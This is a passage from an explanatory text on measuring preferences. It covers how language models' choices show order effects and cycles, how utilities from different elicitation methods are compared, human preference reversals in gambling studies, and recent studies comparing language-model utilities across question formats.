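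Nearly all combinations of probabilities close to 50% satisfy the triangle inequalities, so the Bayes factor for the mixture would be almost 1/0.05 = 20. Only about 12% of them satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, so the Bayes factor for weak stochastic transitivity would be about 1. The Bayes factors would clearly favour the mixture, even though the language model never compared the gambles. Analysing each presentation order separately would show whether this happened.

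Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured order effects directly. They asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation. Some questions offered the same portfolio twice, under the labels A and B. A model whose choices depend only on the portfolios should give each label a 50% probability, but nine of the 12 models strongly favoured one. GPT-4o's average score on this test corresponds to a 99.5% probability for the favoured label.

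To correct for this, Buchanan and Foster presented every pair in both orders and averaged the log-odds. They then looked at triples in which the model preferred the first portfolio to the second and the second to the third, or the reverse, and checked whether its choice between the first and third was consistent with those preferences. Random choices would be consistent half the time. Eleven of the models were consistent in at least 95% of these triples, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was consistent in 86%.

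A single formula also accounts for most of the choices. It gives a portfolio the utility

μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β measures aversion to risk. For the seven models with downloadable weights, differences in this utility explain 89–98% of the variation in the corrected log-odds. One utility function therefore seems nearly enough for these choices. But consistency is easier here than with moral judgments, because any fixed way of trading off return against risk produces a ranking.

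The gaps between utilities are less stable than their order. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than either of the other two. This shouldn't change the odds between the original two, but it did for every model. The average scores correspond to a change in the odds by a factor of about 1.2 for Llama 3.1 8B and about 15 for Gemma 4 31B. Utilities fitted to choice frequencies from pairs may therefore give the wrong gaps for larger menus, even if they give the right order.

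### When presentation order belongs in the description

Cycles in one presentation order don't always mean that a model lacks a ranking. Suppose a model rates three of the acts in the moral study by how wrong they are, giving the squirrel a score of 2, the blind date 1 and the bake sale 0. It also adds 1.5 to whichever act comes first. The log-odds of choosing the first act are then its score plus 1.5, minus the score of the second:

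| Pair | Milder act first | Worse act first |
|---|---|---|
| bake sale, date | 0 + 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, so bake sale | 1 + 1.5 − 0 = 2.5, so date |
| date, squirrel | 1 + 1.5 − 2 = 0.5, so date | 2 + 1.5 − 1 = 2.5, so squirrel |
| bake sale, squirrel | 0 + 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so squirrel | 2 + 1.5 − 0 = 3.5, so squirrel |

The majority choices form a cycle when the milder act comes first and a ranking when the worse act comes first. Averaging the probabilities gives 65% for the date over the bake sale, 65% for the squirrel over the date and 80% for the squirrel over the bake sale, which matches the scores. Wasson and colleagues warn that averaging can create a ranking that the model doesn't have, but in this case the model does have the ranking.

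We can tell these cases apart by checking whether presentation order has the same effect on every pair. If it does, the log-odds of choosing the act presented first, summed over the two orders, should be the same for every pair. In the example, the sums are 0.5 + 2.5 = 3 for the first two pairs and −0.5 + 3.5 = 3 for the last. Wasson and colleagues have published their probabilities, so anyone can run this check on their 60 sets. The correction that Buchanan and Foster use also assumes a constant effect, and we could test that assumption in the same way with their data.

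Including "shown first" in the description is useful if the totals match, but if every pair needs its own bonus, it only redescribes the cyclic choices as transitive.

A more flexible description splits each act into two options, one shown first and one shown second, without assuming a constant bonus for position. This makes cycles of three impossible, because two options shown in the same position are never compared. A test that counts only cyclic triples would find none, whatever the model chose.

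However, longer cycles can remain. Suppose a model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A in both presentation orders. Then A-first beats B-second, which beats C-first, which beats A-second, which beats B-first, which beats C-second, which beats A-first. Including position in the description of each option therefore doesn't remove a cycle that appears in both orders.

The tables of Wasson and colleagues seem to contain such cycles. For GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek, the tables list the same three acts in the same sequence in both presentation orders. If the sequence gives the direction of the cycle, both models rate interrupting a mayor's speech as worse than telling a woman that she looks like her overweight bulldog, that insult as worse than a former general's statement that he would never buy an American product, and the general's statement as worse than interrupting the mayor. To remove this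 cycle, we would need another difference that depends on the pairing, as cowardice does for Maurice, and a reason why it affects how wrong the acts are.

A constant bonus for the act that comes first may show that the model has a stable ranking of the acts, but a user who asks once still gets an answer that depends partly on their order. On questions of fact, redescribing the choices can't justify a cycle. A city's population doesn't depend on the city it is compared with, so any cycle in a model's answers about which city has more people contains at least one error.

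The same applies when developers use language models to judge which of two answers is better. *Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tests whether such judgments are transitive and whether they stay the same when the two answers swap places. Chawla and colleagues also cite Yi Xu and others, who found cycles in the preferences of language-model judges.

These cycles matter because developers often rank models by how well they do against a common baseline. Suppose a judge prefers X's answers to Y's, Y's to Z's and Z's to X's. With X as the baseline, Z wins and Y loses, so Z ranks above Y, although the judge prefers Y when it compares the two directly. With Y as the baseline, X ranks above Z, although the judge prefers Z to X. Treating an answer as a different option when it faces a different opponent would make the judge's preferences transitive, but it wouldn't tell the developer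 which model to use.

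## How utilities from different elicitation methods can be compared

An experimenter can find out what people prefer by having them choose between options, rate or price the options, or act in some task. Each of these *elicitation methods* can yield its own utility function for the same person. Two such functions can't be compared by checking whether each option gets the same number in both, because the size of fitted utilities depends on how noisy the answers are.

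### Noise changes the size of the numbers

Suppose a diner values the burrito at 3, the pasta at 2 and the sushi at 0. *Comparing internet and face-to-face surveys as methods for eliciting preferences*, a study of social care in England, uses a standard model of noisy choice. The study's formula, applied to two options, is the Bradley–Terry formula with one more number, θ:

P(x over y) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ(v(x) − v(y)))).

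Here v is how much the diner values each dish and θ is the *scale parameter*, which is smaller when her answers are noisier. Suppose θ is 1 when she answers on paper and 0.5 when she answers by phone:

| | Paper | Phone |
|---|---|---|
| Burrito over pasta | 73% | 62% |
| Pasta over sushi | 88% | 73% |
| Burrito over sushi | 95% | 82% |
| Fitted utilities of burrito, pasta and sushi | 3, 2, 0 | 1.5, 1, 0 |

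An observer sees only the percentages. The formula multiplies θ by the gap in value, so a small gap with little noise gives the same percentage as a large gap with a lot of noise. A Bradley–Terry fit in effect sets θ to 1, so it makes the phone utilities half as large. Someone comparing the numbers would conclude that the diner likes burritos less on the phone, although her preferences are the same.

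Ratios of utility differences are the same in both columns because θ multiplies both differences and cancels out. For example, the gap between burrito and pasta is half the gap between pasta and sushi in each column.

This requires the noise to shrink every gap by the same factor, and some kinds of noise don't. Suppose θ is 1 on the phone too, but the diner mishears one question in five and answers it at random. The percentages become 68%, 80% and 86%, and the log-odds become 0.78, 1.42 and 1.83 instead of 1, 2 and 3. The largest gap shrinks by 39% and the smallest by 22%, so the ratios between the gaps change too.

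### Comparing the order

A rank correlation avoids the problem of scale because it uses only the order of the options. Spearman's version, for n options without ties, is

1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between an option's two ranks. It is 1 if both methods give the same order and −1 if they give opposite orders.

Two rankings can be highly correlated even if they disagree about the position of every item. Suppose two methods each produce a ranking of ten dishes, and the second ranking swaps first place with second, third with fourth, and so on. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is still 0.94.

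A low correlation can also hide agreement, because noise makes rankings differ even when the underlying preferences are the same. The usual correction relies on each method's *reliability*, which is the correlation between two runs of that method. If the errors in the two methods are independent, the observed correlation can be expected to be at most the square root of the product of the reliabilities. With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, the ceiling is

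√(0.8 × 0.7) ≈ 0.75.

If the observed correlation were 0.6, the estimated correlation between the underlying utilities would then be about 0.6/0.75 = 0.8. The correction is exact only for ordinary correlations between numbers and is approximate for ranks. It also removes only random error. If a method is biased in the same way on both runs, the bias raises its reliability.

### Predicting one method's choices from the other's utilities

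A more demanding comparison is to fit utilities to the answers from one method and use them to predict choices made under the other. Unlike a single correlation, this shows which pairs the predictions get wrong.

Noise limits the accuracy here too. If the diner faces each of her three pairs equally often, her true utilities predict 85% of her choices on paper but only 72% by phone. An accuracy of 72% is therefore the best possible for phone choices, though it would be poor for paper ones. A fair benchmark for utilities fitted to her paper answers is how well utilities fitted to some of her phone answers predict the other phone answers. If both are right about 72% of those answers, using the paper utilities loses no accuracy.

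Predicting how often the diner chooses each dish is harder than predicting which one she chooses more often. The utilities fitted to her choices on paper imply that she will take the burrito over the sushi 95% of the time, but by phone she does so only 82% of the time. Halving all of these utilities would correct this prediction and the other two.

### Fitting both methods at once

In 1993, Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere published a test of whether a single factor of this kind can account for the whole difference between two sets of choices. It has three steps:

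1. Fit utilities to each set of choices separately, and add the two log-likelihoods.
2. Fit both sets together, with the same utilities for both but a free scale factor for the second. The scale of the first is set to 1, as *Do labeled versus unlabeled treatments of alternatives' names influence stated choice outputs?* explains for comparing several types of question.
3. Double the amount by which the log-likelihood falls from the first step to the second, and compare the result with a chi-squared distribution.

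The joint fit is never better than the separate ones, because it has fewer free numbers. With n options, each separate fit has n − 1 free utilities, since one option's utility is fixed at zero. The joint fit has n − 1 utilities and one scale factor. The difference gives the degrees of freedom:

2(n − 1) − n = n − 2.

For ten options, the chi-squared test has 18 − 10 = 8 degrees of freedom. If the two methods share the same utilities apart from scale, the test statistic will exceed 15.5 only about 5% of the time.

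Suppose the log-likelihoods are −410 and −480 for the separate fits, or −890 in total, and −896 for the joint fit. The statistic is 2 × 6 = 12, so the data are compatible with common utilities. The experimenter can then test whether the methods are equally noisy by also setting the second scale factor to 1. If this lowers the log-likelihood to −905, the new statistic is 2 × 9 = 18. This exceeds the threshold of 3.8 for one degree of freedom, so the methods are not equally noisy.

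With only two options, the test has no degrees of freedom. A difference in noise can explain any difference in the size of the single utility gap, unless the two methods favour different options. With three options, the test checks only the ratio of the two gaps.

Researchers also use this test to compare groups of people. *Preferred Attributes of Care Pathways for Obstructive Sleep Apnoea* compared diagnosed patients with people at high risk of the condition. The test statistic exceeded the critical value of 40.11 (27 degrees of freedom), so pooling the two groups would have been inappropriate.

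Once the test rejects common utilities, it can no longer measure the difference in noise. *Incorporating end-users' voices into the development of an implant for HIV prevention* compared South Africa and Zimbabwe and rejected common utilities (test statistic 44.47, p < 0.01). The researchers therefore could not test for a difference in scale and analysed the countries separately.

To estimate how two sets of choices differ in both preferences and noise, we have to assume that at least one preference is the same in both sets. *Public preferences regarding data linkage for research*, which compared Scotland and Sweden, assumed that preferences about the purpose of the research were the same in both countries. The paper chose this feature because an earlier model found no significant difference in its effect between the countries. But that model didn't allow the amount of noise to differ, so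 a difference in noise could have hidden a real difference in preference.

The test can also reject common utilities because its model of noise is wrong. The diner who mishears one phone question in five has the same preferences on paper and by phone, but no single factor turns 1, 2 and 3 into 0.78, 1.42 and 1.83, so the test would reject with enough answers. With few answers, it may miss a large difference in preferences.

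### Money as a common unit

Another way to remove the scale is to measure utility gaps in money. Suppose the experimenter sometimes adds cash to the dish the diner likes less. When the diner chooses on paper, each dollar raises the log-odds of choosing that dish by 0.5, so the utility gap of 1 between burrito and pasta is worth 1/0.5 = $2. By phone, each dollar raises the log-odds by 0.25, but the gap is also halved, to 0.5, so it is still worth $2.

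Dollar amounts are easier to interpret than ratios of gaps between dishes, but comparing them across methods requires both that each extra dollar is worth the same to the diner and that money matters as much, relative to food, under each method. If she attends more to money when naming a price than when choosing a meal, a dollar is a different unit in each method. Dollar amounts are also hard to compare between people, because a dollar may matter more to a poor person than to a rich one.

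### Preference reversals

Psychologists found a case in which even the order of two options depends on the method. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, had 173 students choose between bets with nearly the same average payoff, such as these:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| P bet | 99% to win $4 | 1% to lose $1 | $3.95 |
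| $ bet | 33% to win $16 | 67% to lose $2 | $3.94 |

The P bet has the higher chance of winning, and the $ bet has the bigger prize. About an hour later, the students imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for.

The students chose the P bet about half the time, but in 83% of those cases they put a higher price on the $ bet. This is a *preference reversal*. When they chose the $ bet, they priced the P bet higher only 6% of the time. Careless answers alone would probably not produce such a large difference. Indifference is also a poor explanation, because the students who reversed said they preferred the chosen P bet as strongly as those who didn't.

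The bets in that experiment were imaginary, so Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated it with 14 students who played for money. They reminded the students of their earlier answers and urged them to reconsider before giving final ones. The students still priced the $ bet higher in 56% of the cases in which they chose the P bet, compared with 11% for the opposite reversal.

*Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (Loomes and Pogrebna, 2017) reports that the economists David Grether and Charles Plott at first expected preference reversals to disappear, or at least become much rarer, with stronger incentives and stricter controls. The reversals persisted in Grether and Plott's experiments, published in 1979 as *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*.

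Lichtenstein and Slovic attributed the reversals to how people price bets. Someone pricing a bet starts with the amount she could win, because it is in dollars, like the price, and then adjusts downwards for the chance of not winning it. If she adjusts too little, she prices the bet with the big prize too high. She has no such starting point when she chooses between two bets.

Another of their experiments, with 49 pairs of bets, supports this. The larger the $ bet's prize was relative to the P bet's, the more people priced the $ bet higher (a correlation of 0.55), but this ratio had almost no relation to how many chose the P bet (−0.03). The size of the possible losses strongly affected which bet people chose but not which one they priced higher.

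### A cycle or a difference between methods?

Suppose someone chooses the P bet over the $ bet but prices the P bet at $4 and the $ bet at $6. If she values each bet the same as its price, she prefers the $ bet to $5 and $5 to the P bet. Together with her choice, these preferences form a cycle.

But she never chose between $5 and either bet. The observer inferred those two preferences from her prices, which requires assuming *procedure invariance*, that equivalent elicitation methods yield the same preference order. A reversal could therefore come from intransitive preferences, or from transitive preferences that her prices don't accurately reflect.

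Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, separated the two possibilities by having people make the missing choices. They offered each bet against a sure amount of money, and looked at reversals in which that amount fell between the two prices. In the example, the amount would be $5. There are four possible results:

| $ bet or $5? | P bet or $5? | Diagnosis | Share of reversals |
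|---|---|---|---|
| $ bet | $5 | intransitive choices | 10.0% |
| $5 | $5 | $ bet priced too high | 65.5% |
| $ bet | P bet | P bet priced too low | 6.1% |
| $5 | P bet | both prices wrong | 18.4% |

Only the first result is a cycle of choices. In the other 90% of reversals, the three choices are transitive and at least one price conflicts with them. Regret theory therefore can't explain most reversals, because it attributes them to cycles like the one among gambles A, B and C. Tversky and colleagues instead proposed *scale compatibility*, the idea that people give payoffs more weight when they answer in money than when they choose.

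Loomes and Pogrebna questioned how precise this diagnosis was. Tversky and colleagues fixed the sure amounts in advance, so they could have missed people whose choices form cycles only at other amounts. They also rewarded participants according to which bet they priced higher, not how accurately they priced each bet. Someone who wanted the $ bet could price it at $6 or $60 and receive the same thing.

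Noise is another problem, because it can produce cycles that mostly run in one direction. Suppose someone chooses each bet half the time when offered both, and also chooses each of them half the time against £6. Her preferences satisfy weak stochastic transitivity. But her choices about the $ bet are more variable, so against £8 she still takes the $ bet 27% of the time and the P bet only 7%. If she makes each of the three choices once, she produces a cycle in the direction of the usual reversal with probability

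0.27 × 0.93 × 0.5 ≈ 12.6%,

and a cycle in the opposite direction with probability 0.5 × 0.07 × 0.73 ≈ 2.6%. Among a hundred such people, an experimenter would see about 13 cycles one way and three the other, and might conclude that they were intransitive.

### The diagnosis with repeated choices

Loomes and Pogrebna therefore asked each question several times. In their second experiment, 184 people chose eight times between a 25% chance of £50 (the $ bet) and an 80% chance of £12 (the P bet). They also chose four times between each bet and each sure amount from £4 to £11, in whole pounds. The researchers used the choices about sure amounts to estimate the amount that each person found exactly as good as each bet.

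The same people also used a slider to state a value for each bet on four occasions. The screen did not mention prices or selling. A participant who stopped the slider at £7.50 indicated that she would rather play the bet than receive £7.50, but would rather receive £7.60 than play. In theory, her choices provide the same information.

| | Values inferred from choices | Values stated directly |
|---|---|---|
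| Average for the $ bet | £6.55 | £18.32 |
| Average for the P bet | £8.18 | £8.87 |
| People with the usual reversal | 12 | 117 |
| People with the opposite reversal | 1 | 1 |

The inferred values mostly agreed with the direct choices between the bets, so intransitive choices can explain few of the reversals. This confirms the main conclusion of Tversky and colleagues. But people stated higher values for both bets than their choices implied, whereas the 1990 study found that some people priced the P bet too low.

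Cross-prediction gives an even clearer result. Of the 184 people, 179 chose one bet more often than the other. The inferred values predict the bet they chose more often for 153 of them (85%), while the stated values predict it for only 58 (32%), which is worse than chance.

Low reliability can't easily explain the weak correlation between the stated and inferred values. Across people, the rank correlation was 0.17 for the $ bet and 0.31 for the P bet. But the stated values for this $ bet had a correlation of 0.92 with those for a similar $ bet, and the correlation for two similar P bets was 0.85. If the stated values for the $ bet have a reliability of about 0.92, noise alone would explain a correlation of 0.17 only if the inferred values had a reliability of about 0.03. Values that were almost entirely random would be unlikely to predict the direct choices as well as the inferred values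 do. The inferred values have a narrow range, because every sure amount was between £4 and £11, and this may lower the correlation somewhat.

A difference in scale can't explain the results either, since multiplying utilities by a positive number doesn't change the order of two options. A person's four stated values also varied more for the $ bet (an average standard deviation of £4.32) than for the P bet (£0.88), so a model with a single noise level for each method would be wrong even for people whose values agreed.

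Governments sometimes use what people say they would pay for environmental goods to decide which projects to fund. Loomes and Pogrebna warn that if the preference reversals seen in the laboratory also occur with environmental goods, governments may prioritize projects that citizens would not choose.

### Putting the method into the description

A defender of consistency could say that choosing a bet and pricing it involve different options. A person who reverses would then prefer P-bet-when-choosing to $-bet-when-choosing, and $-bet-when-pricing to P-bet-when-pricing. As with labels that include the menu, a utility function would fit any answers she gave, because no option occurs under both methods.

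If an observer labels the P bet as one option when people price it and another when they choose it, the two methods can neither agree nor disagree about its utility. Asking whether prices and choices reveal the same utilities therefore assumes that the bet is the same option in both. Procedure invariance is partly a decision to count the bets as the same under both methods, and partly a claim, which data can refute, that people rank them in the same order under both.

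Broome's rule would allow the finer labels only if the way a question is asked could justify a preference. There is some case for this with selling prices, because an owner who sells a ticket gives something up, unlike a person choosing between two tickets. Lichtenstein and Slovic found that people made fewer of the usual reversals when asked for the most they would pay instead of the least they would accept. But Loomes and Pogrebna removed all mention of selling and still found 117 reversals. It is hard to see how moving a slider gave those people a reason to value a bet differently.

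The description can also include the elicitation method but limit what it affects. Swait and Louviere let the method change the amount of noise but not the utilities. Scale compatibility allows a larger effect, because the method can change the weight on payoffs, but that weight applies to every option with a payoff. A common weight therefore makes predictions about new options, as the bonus for being shown first does. Tversky and colleagues found a similar reversal in choices involving the timing of payments, and explained it by the same extra weight on payoffs. Separate labels for each bet and method could not have predicted that reversal.

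### Are preferences measured or made?

Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler compared views of preference to three baseball umpires. The first calls balls and strikes as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third claims they are nothing until he calls them. On the first view, people have preferences before anyone asks, and each method measures them with some bias. On the third, people often construct a preference while answering, and the method affects it. Tversky and Thaler thought the evidence on preference reversals best supported the third view.

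The correlations that Loomes and Pogrebna found are what we would expect if people construct their answers. People were consistent when they used the same method on similar bets, but their stated values predicted their choices poorly. Someone who thinks people already have preferences before they are asked can reply that people differ in their biases. If one person always starts from the prize and another doesn't, each person's stated values will be consistent across bets but will still be a poor guide to what they prefer. This explanation fits the data only if the differences in bias are large compared with the differences in preference.

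A more modest version of this view is that people have preferences but know them only roughly. In 1986, Kenneth MacCrimmon and a colleague suggested that this could explain reversals. Nobody can sensibly value the P bet, an 80% chance of £12, at more than £12, but someone unsure about the $ bet, a 25% chance of £50, could name a much higher figure. This uncertainty probably contributes, since stated values varied much more for the $ bet. But 85 of the 184 people typically valued the $ bet at more than £12 and still chose the P bet, which pays at most £12, all eight times. If they had merely been unsure, they should have chosen the $ bet some of the time.

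Experience could help separate the views, since practice and feedback should help people discover any preferences they already have. Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, studied practice and feedback in and outside markets to explain why market experiments seemed to conflict with experiments on individual choice. But even if preference reversals became rarer with practice, people might have learned a better rule for setting prices, or constructed a preference once and then remembered it.

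When elicitation methods disagree, what a researcher should do depends on whether people have preferences before they answer. If they do, she should look for the least biased method, or model each method's bias and correct for it. Calling the $ bet "overpriced" already treats choices as the standard, though Loomes and Pogrebna use the word only as shorthand and remain agnostic about which answers reveal a true preference. If people construct preferences as they answer, there may be no true utility function to recover. The researcher should then report which method she used, and use one that resembles the decision she wants to predict.

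Preference construction can also be a matter of degree. People don't need to work out whether £11 is better than £4, and the share of choices for the $ bet fell steadily from 71% to 15% as the sure amount rose from £4 to £11. Different methods are likely to agree about options that are clearly better or worse. They are more likely to disagree when each option is better in one respect, as with the P bet and the $ bet, because the answer then depends on how much weight each respect gets.

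## Whether language-model utilities agree across elicitation methods

Several studies in 2026 compared elicitation methods on language models, and the methods disagreed more often than they agreed. The methods often differ in more than the form of the answer, so it is hard to tell whether a disagreement comes from the preferences or from the questions.

### Prices for items and prices for exchanges

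Ford and colleagues tested whether six language models give consistent answers about what a person prefers. Suppose a traveller tells a model what she likes in a hotel, and the model estimates that she would pay at most $300 for room A and $380 for room B. If A costs $200 and B costs $250, those estimates imply that A would leave her $100 better off and B $130, so B's price could rise by $30 before she stopped preferring it.

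The researchers take the utility of an offer to be the utility of the item minus its price, which assumes that every dollar is worth the same to the user. In an item question, the model states the most the user would pay for an item. In an offer question, the model states how much the price of one offer would have to change to make the user indifferent between that offer and another. The researchers wrote three descriptions of a user's preferences for each of three domains (flights, apartments and hotels), giving nine sets of questions. They asked each model 300 questions, 15 times each.

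One of their local tests compares an offer question with two item questions. If the model answered that room B had to become $20 cheaper, its answers would differ by $50 and favour different rooms. The other compares A and B through a third offer, C. If C is worth $50 more to the traveller than A, and B is worth $20 less than C, then B should be worth $30 more than A.

A joint test uses all the questions in a set and fits the item utilities that minimize the squared errors, much as HodgeRank does. Ford and colleagues then resample the answers to estimate how large the errors would be from random variation alone. Five models failed this test in all nine sets, and Qwen failed in four.

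| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels | Item and offer prices disagree | They favour opposite offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $17 | $38 | $109 | 41 of 48 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $8 | $48 | $104 | 37 of 48 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | $15 | $52 | $106 | 40 of 48 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | $11 | $74 | $128 | 31 of 48 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | $18 | $142 | $198 | 42 of 48 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | $18 | $65 | $247 | 20 of 48 | 1 |

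The dollar amounts are the root-mean-square errors that remain after fitting the best utility function, averaged over three sets. The last two columns count only statistically significant results.

For flights and apartments, the errors are 2–6% of the listed prices, which may be small enough to ignore. For hotels they are 19–45%. Part of this difference comes from the design. Each flight set has 38 questions and up to 19 adjustable utilities, whereas each hotel set has 23 questions and only three, so the hotel fit can accommodate much less inconsistency. The hotel offers also combine three rooms with three prices, so a model that mishandles the listed prices would do badly on them. An experimenter could check this by offering the same room at two prices. The answer should exactly equal the difference between the prices.

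Qwen has the largest dollar errors for hotels but the fewest significant disagreements, because its answers vary more from one attempt to the next. This variation inflates the errors and makes disagreements harder to detect, so the number of failed tests is a poor way to rank the models by consistency.

The test with a third offer gave smaller disagreements. Failure rates ranged from 6% of comparisons for Qwen to 69% for Opus, but the two routes significantly favoured opposite offers in at most four of 96 comparisons. Most of the disagreement is therefore between the two kinds of question, not among the offer questions.

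A shopping assistant built on such answers might recommend a different hotel depending on how it asks the model about the user. The study doesn't show which answer the user would endorse. It also doesn't show that language models are less consistent than people, because Ford and colleagues didn't ask people the same questions.

### A vote and a maximum

Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, found a much larger disagreement. They adapted a survey in which American households voted on policies to improve river water quality. Each model had to advise a household of four on whether to vote for a policy if the household would pay a given tax every year for five years. They used nine policies, ten tax levels from $20 to $3,000 and three household incomes, and collected ten votes for each combination.

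In an earlier round, they had asked the four older models for the highest tax the household should accept for the same policies:

| Model | Yes votes at $3,000 a year, income $75,000 | Typical maximum stated, income $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | $575 to $1,650 |
| GPT-4o mini | 87% | $400 to $1,200 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | not asked |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8% | not asked |

Haiku recommended paying $3,000 every time, but when it was asked for a maximum, its median answer never exceeded $1,650. The household in the second column is richer, which should raise its maximum, so the difference in income makes the contradiction worse. A proper comparison would still use the same income for both questions.

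A tendency to answer "yes" could explain Haiku's votes. The prompt always listed "No" first, and Alexander and Kling haven't yet tested the reverse order. But a fixed tendency to say yes can't fully explain the votes of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o. Both voted yes at almost any price when the policy covered the household's own watershed, but responded to price when it covered a distant one, even though the question and options were worded the same way.

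The stated maximums also vary with the prompt. When the models could reason before naming a figure, rather than replying with only a number, Haiku's answers were 2.8 times as large and GPT-4o's were 2.3 times as large. The size of the gap between votes and maximums therefore depends partly on the wording used to ask for the maximum.

The two newest models, Sonnet 5 and Terra, seem far more sensible. Their support falls as the tax rises, and in the comparisons that could be scored, their votes never imply a lower value for a larger improvement than for a smaller one it includes. We don't know whether their votes and stated figures would agree, because nobody asked them to state a maximum. Consistent votes can also imply values far from what people would pay. At an income of $75,000, the implied values are about four times the human average for Sonnet 5 and six times for Terra.

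### Abstract values and concrete dilemmas

Comparing a model's general principles with its particular decisions is harder than comparing prices, which are in the same unit. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, in two ways for each of 24 models. For the *stated* ranking, they asked the model which of two values mattered more. For the *revealed* ranking, they gave it 3,000 dilemmas, each a choice between two actions that served different values, and scored the values according to the actions it chose. They calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings.

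Each kind of question had a forced version, in which the model had to pick a side, and an expanded version, in which it could also answer "equal preference" or "depends". The researchers dropped those neutral answers before ranking the values.

| Abstract questions | Dilemmas | Result |
|---|---|---|
| forced | forced | varies widely between models, about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| expanded | forced | higher for most models, about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
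| expanded | expanded | near zero or negative for many models |

More capable models also had higher correlations when the abstract questions were expanded and the dilemmas were forced. The rank correlation between this agreement and capability was 0.58 across 16 models, compared with −0.2 when both kinds of question were forced.

Mahajan and colleagues think that dropping neutral answers removes weak preferences and leaves firm ones. A sceptic could say that they discarded the inconvenient answers and found agreement in the rest. Every model gave neutral answers to at least 48% of the abstract questions, and some gave them to all. There are 120 pairs of the 16 values, so even the model with the fewest neutral answers would have only about 62 decisive comparisons left.

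The researchers didn't use the dilemmas to decide which abstract answers to drop, so they couldn't have tuned the filter to match them. This rules out the crudest version of the sceptic's objection. Dropping answers can also distort a ranking in ways that would reduce agreement. Suppose a model puts privacy above creativity and adaptability but answers "depends" when privacy is compared with anything else. Privacy then wins 100% of its remaining comparisons and ranks above truthfulness, which wins ten and loses one.

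Random variation can't explain the improvement either. If only the reliability of the abstract ranking changed, a rise from 0.2 to 0.7 would mean that its reliability rose about 12-fold (3.5 squared). The forced ranking's reliability would then be at most 0.08, so two runs would produce almost unrelated rankings. But the researchers switched off random sampling, so two runs should give nearly the same answers. When a model that would otherwise answer "depends" has to choose, its choice may follow something arbitrary but stable, such as the order or wording of the options. Dropping those answers would then be justified.

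Giving the model more ways to answer might also change its decisive answers. An experimenter could test this by keeping only the pairs on which the model was decisive in the expanded version and ranking the values by its forced answers to those pairs. If the correlation rose to 0.7, dropping the other pairs would explain the improvement. If it stayed at 0.2, the extra options must have changed the answers. The experimenter could also check whether the model's choices in dilemmas split about evenly between two values it had called equal. If the model consistently favored one, the neutral answer would have hidden a preference.

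Even if the filter is fair, a correlation of 0.7 describes only the comparisons that the model did not decline. It does not show that the model has a complete ranking of 16 values and acts on it.

The near-zero correlation when both versions are expanded could simply reflect a shortage of data, so it doesn't show that firm preferences disagree. Some models answered nearly all the dilemmas neutrally. Mahajan and colleagues excluded those with more than 99% neutral answers, but a model with 95% would still leave only 150 of the 3,000 dilemmas to rank 16 values. The result does show that many of these models avoid ranking the values in a concrete case when a neutral answer is allowed, which a forced choice conceals.

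The researchers also tried to close the gap by giving each model its own stated ranking before it answered the dilemmas. This narrowed the gap for a few models and widened it for others, including all the Claude models.

### Choice tests and games

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (October 2026) fitted the same form of utility function to behaviour in 15 choice tests and to behaviour in three games. Most of the tests came from experiments on people, with tasks such as dividing money with another person or paying to retire European emission permits. In the games, the models played against a scripted partner whose rule they were told in the prompt.

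In every case, the utility function depends on the model's own earnings X, the other party's earnings Y and an environmental outcome E. Apart from a constant factor, it is

U = m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + eE, with m + |q| + e = 1.

Here m is the weight on money, a is the share of that weight that goes to the other party, q is the dislike of unequal earnings and e is the weight on the environment. The researchers fit these weights jointly with a measure of how reliably the model picks the better action, which should keep a difference in noise from being mistaken for a difference in values.

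In one of the games, each player has ten tokens per round to keep or contribute to a common project. If each contributed token returns 0.6 tokens to the contributor and 0.8 to the partner, the contributor loses 0.4 tokens for each one contributed and the partner gains 0.8. If we ignore the environment, a player with a = 0.5 should contribute all ten tokens, because 0.5 × (−0.4) + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2 is positive, while a player with a = 0 should contribute none.

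For all three models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, the parameter *a* was close to 0.5 in the choice tests and close to zero in all three games. The weight on the environment was also lower in the games. Utilities fitted to the tests therefore predicted the games badly. Even in the last round, when a player can no longer gain from planning ahead or keeping the partner's goodwill, every model earned more for itself than the tests implied.

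The models may give less weight to a scripted partner than to the recipients in the choice tests, or they may treat a game as something to win. The environmental weights are even harder to compare, because the environment in the choice tests can mean a real cause or a real emission permit, whereas in the games it is a number of abstract units that the researchers scaled to match the possible earnings. A model that gives weight to forests but not to abstract units can have two different values of e without being inconsistent.

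Results from the games agreed better with one another. Abels and colleagues gave the models 23 different instructions about what to value, then used the weights and decision habits fitted in one game to predict choices in another. The predictions were usually at least as accurate as those of an ideal player with the instructed values. This is evidence of a partly shared utility function, although some of the agreement is unsurprising because the prompts for both games contained the same instruction.

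The effect of the instructions also depended strongly on the setting. When told to care only about the environment, the models gave it an average weight of 0.95 in the choice tests, and 0.88, 0.99 and 0.42 in the three games. When told to care only about money, they gave it a weight of 0.98 in the games but 0.63 in the choice tests.

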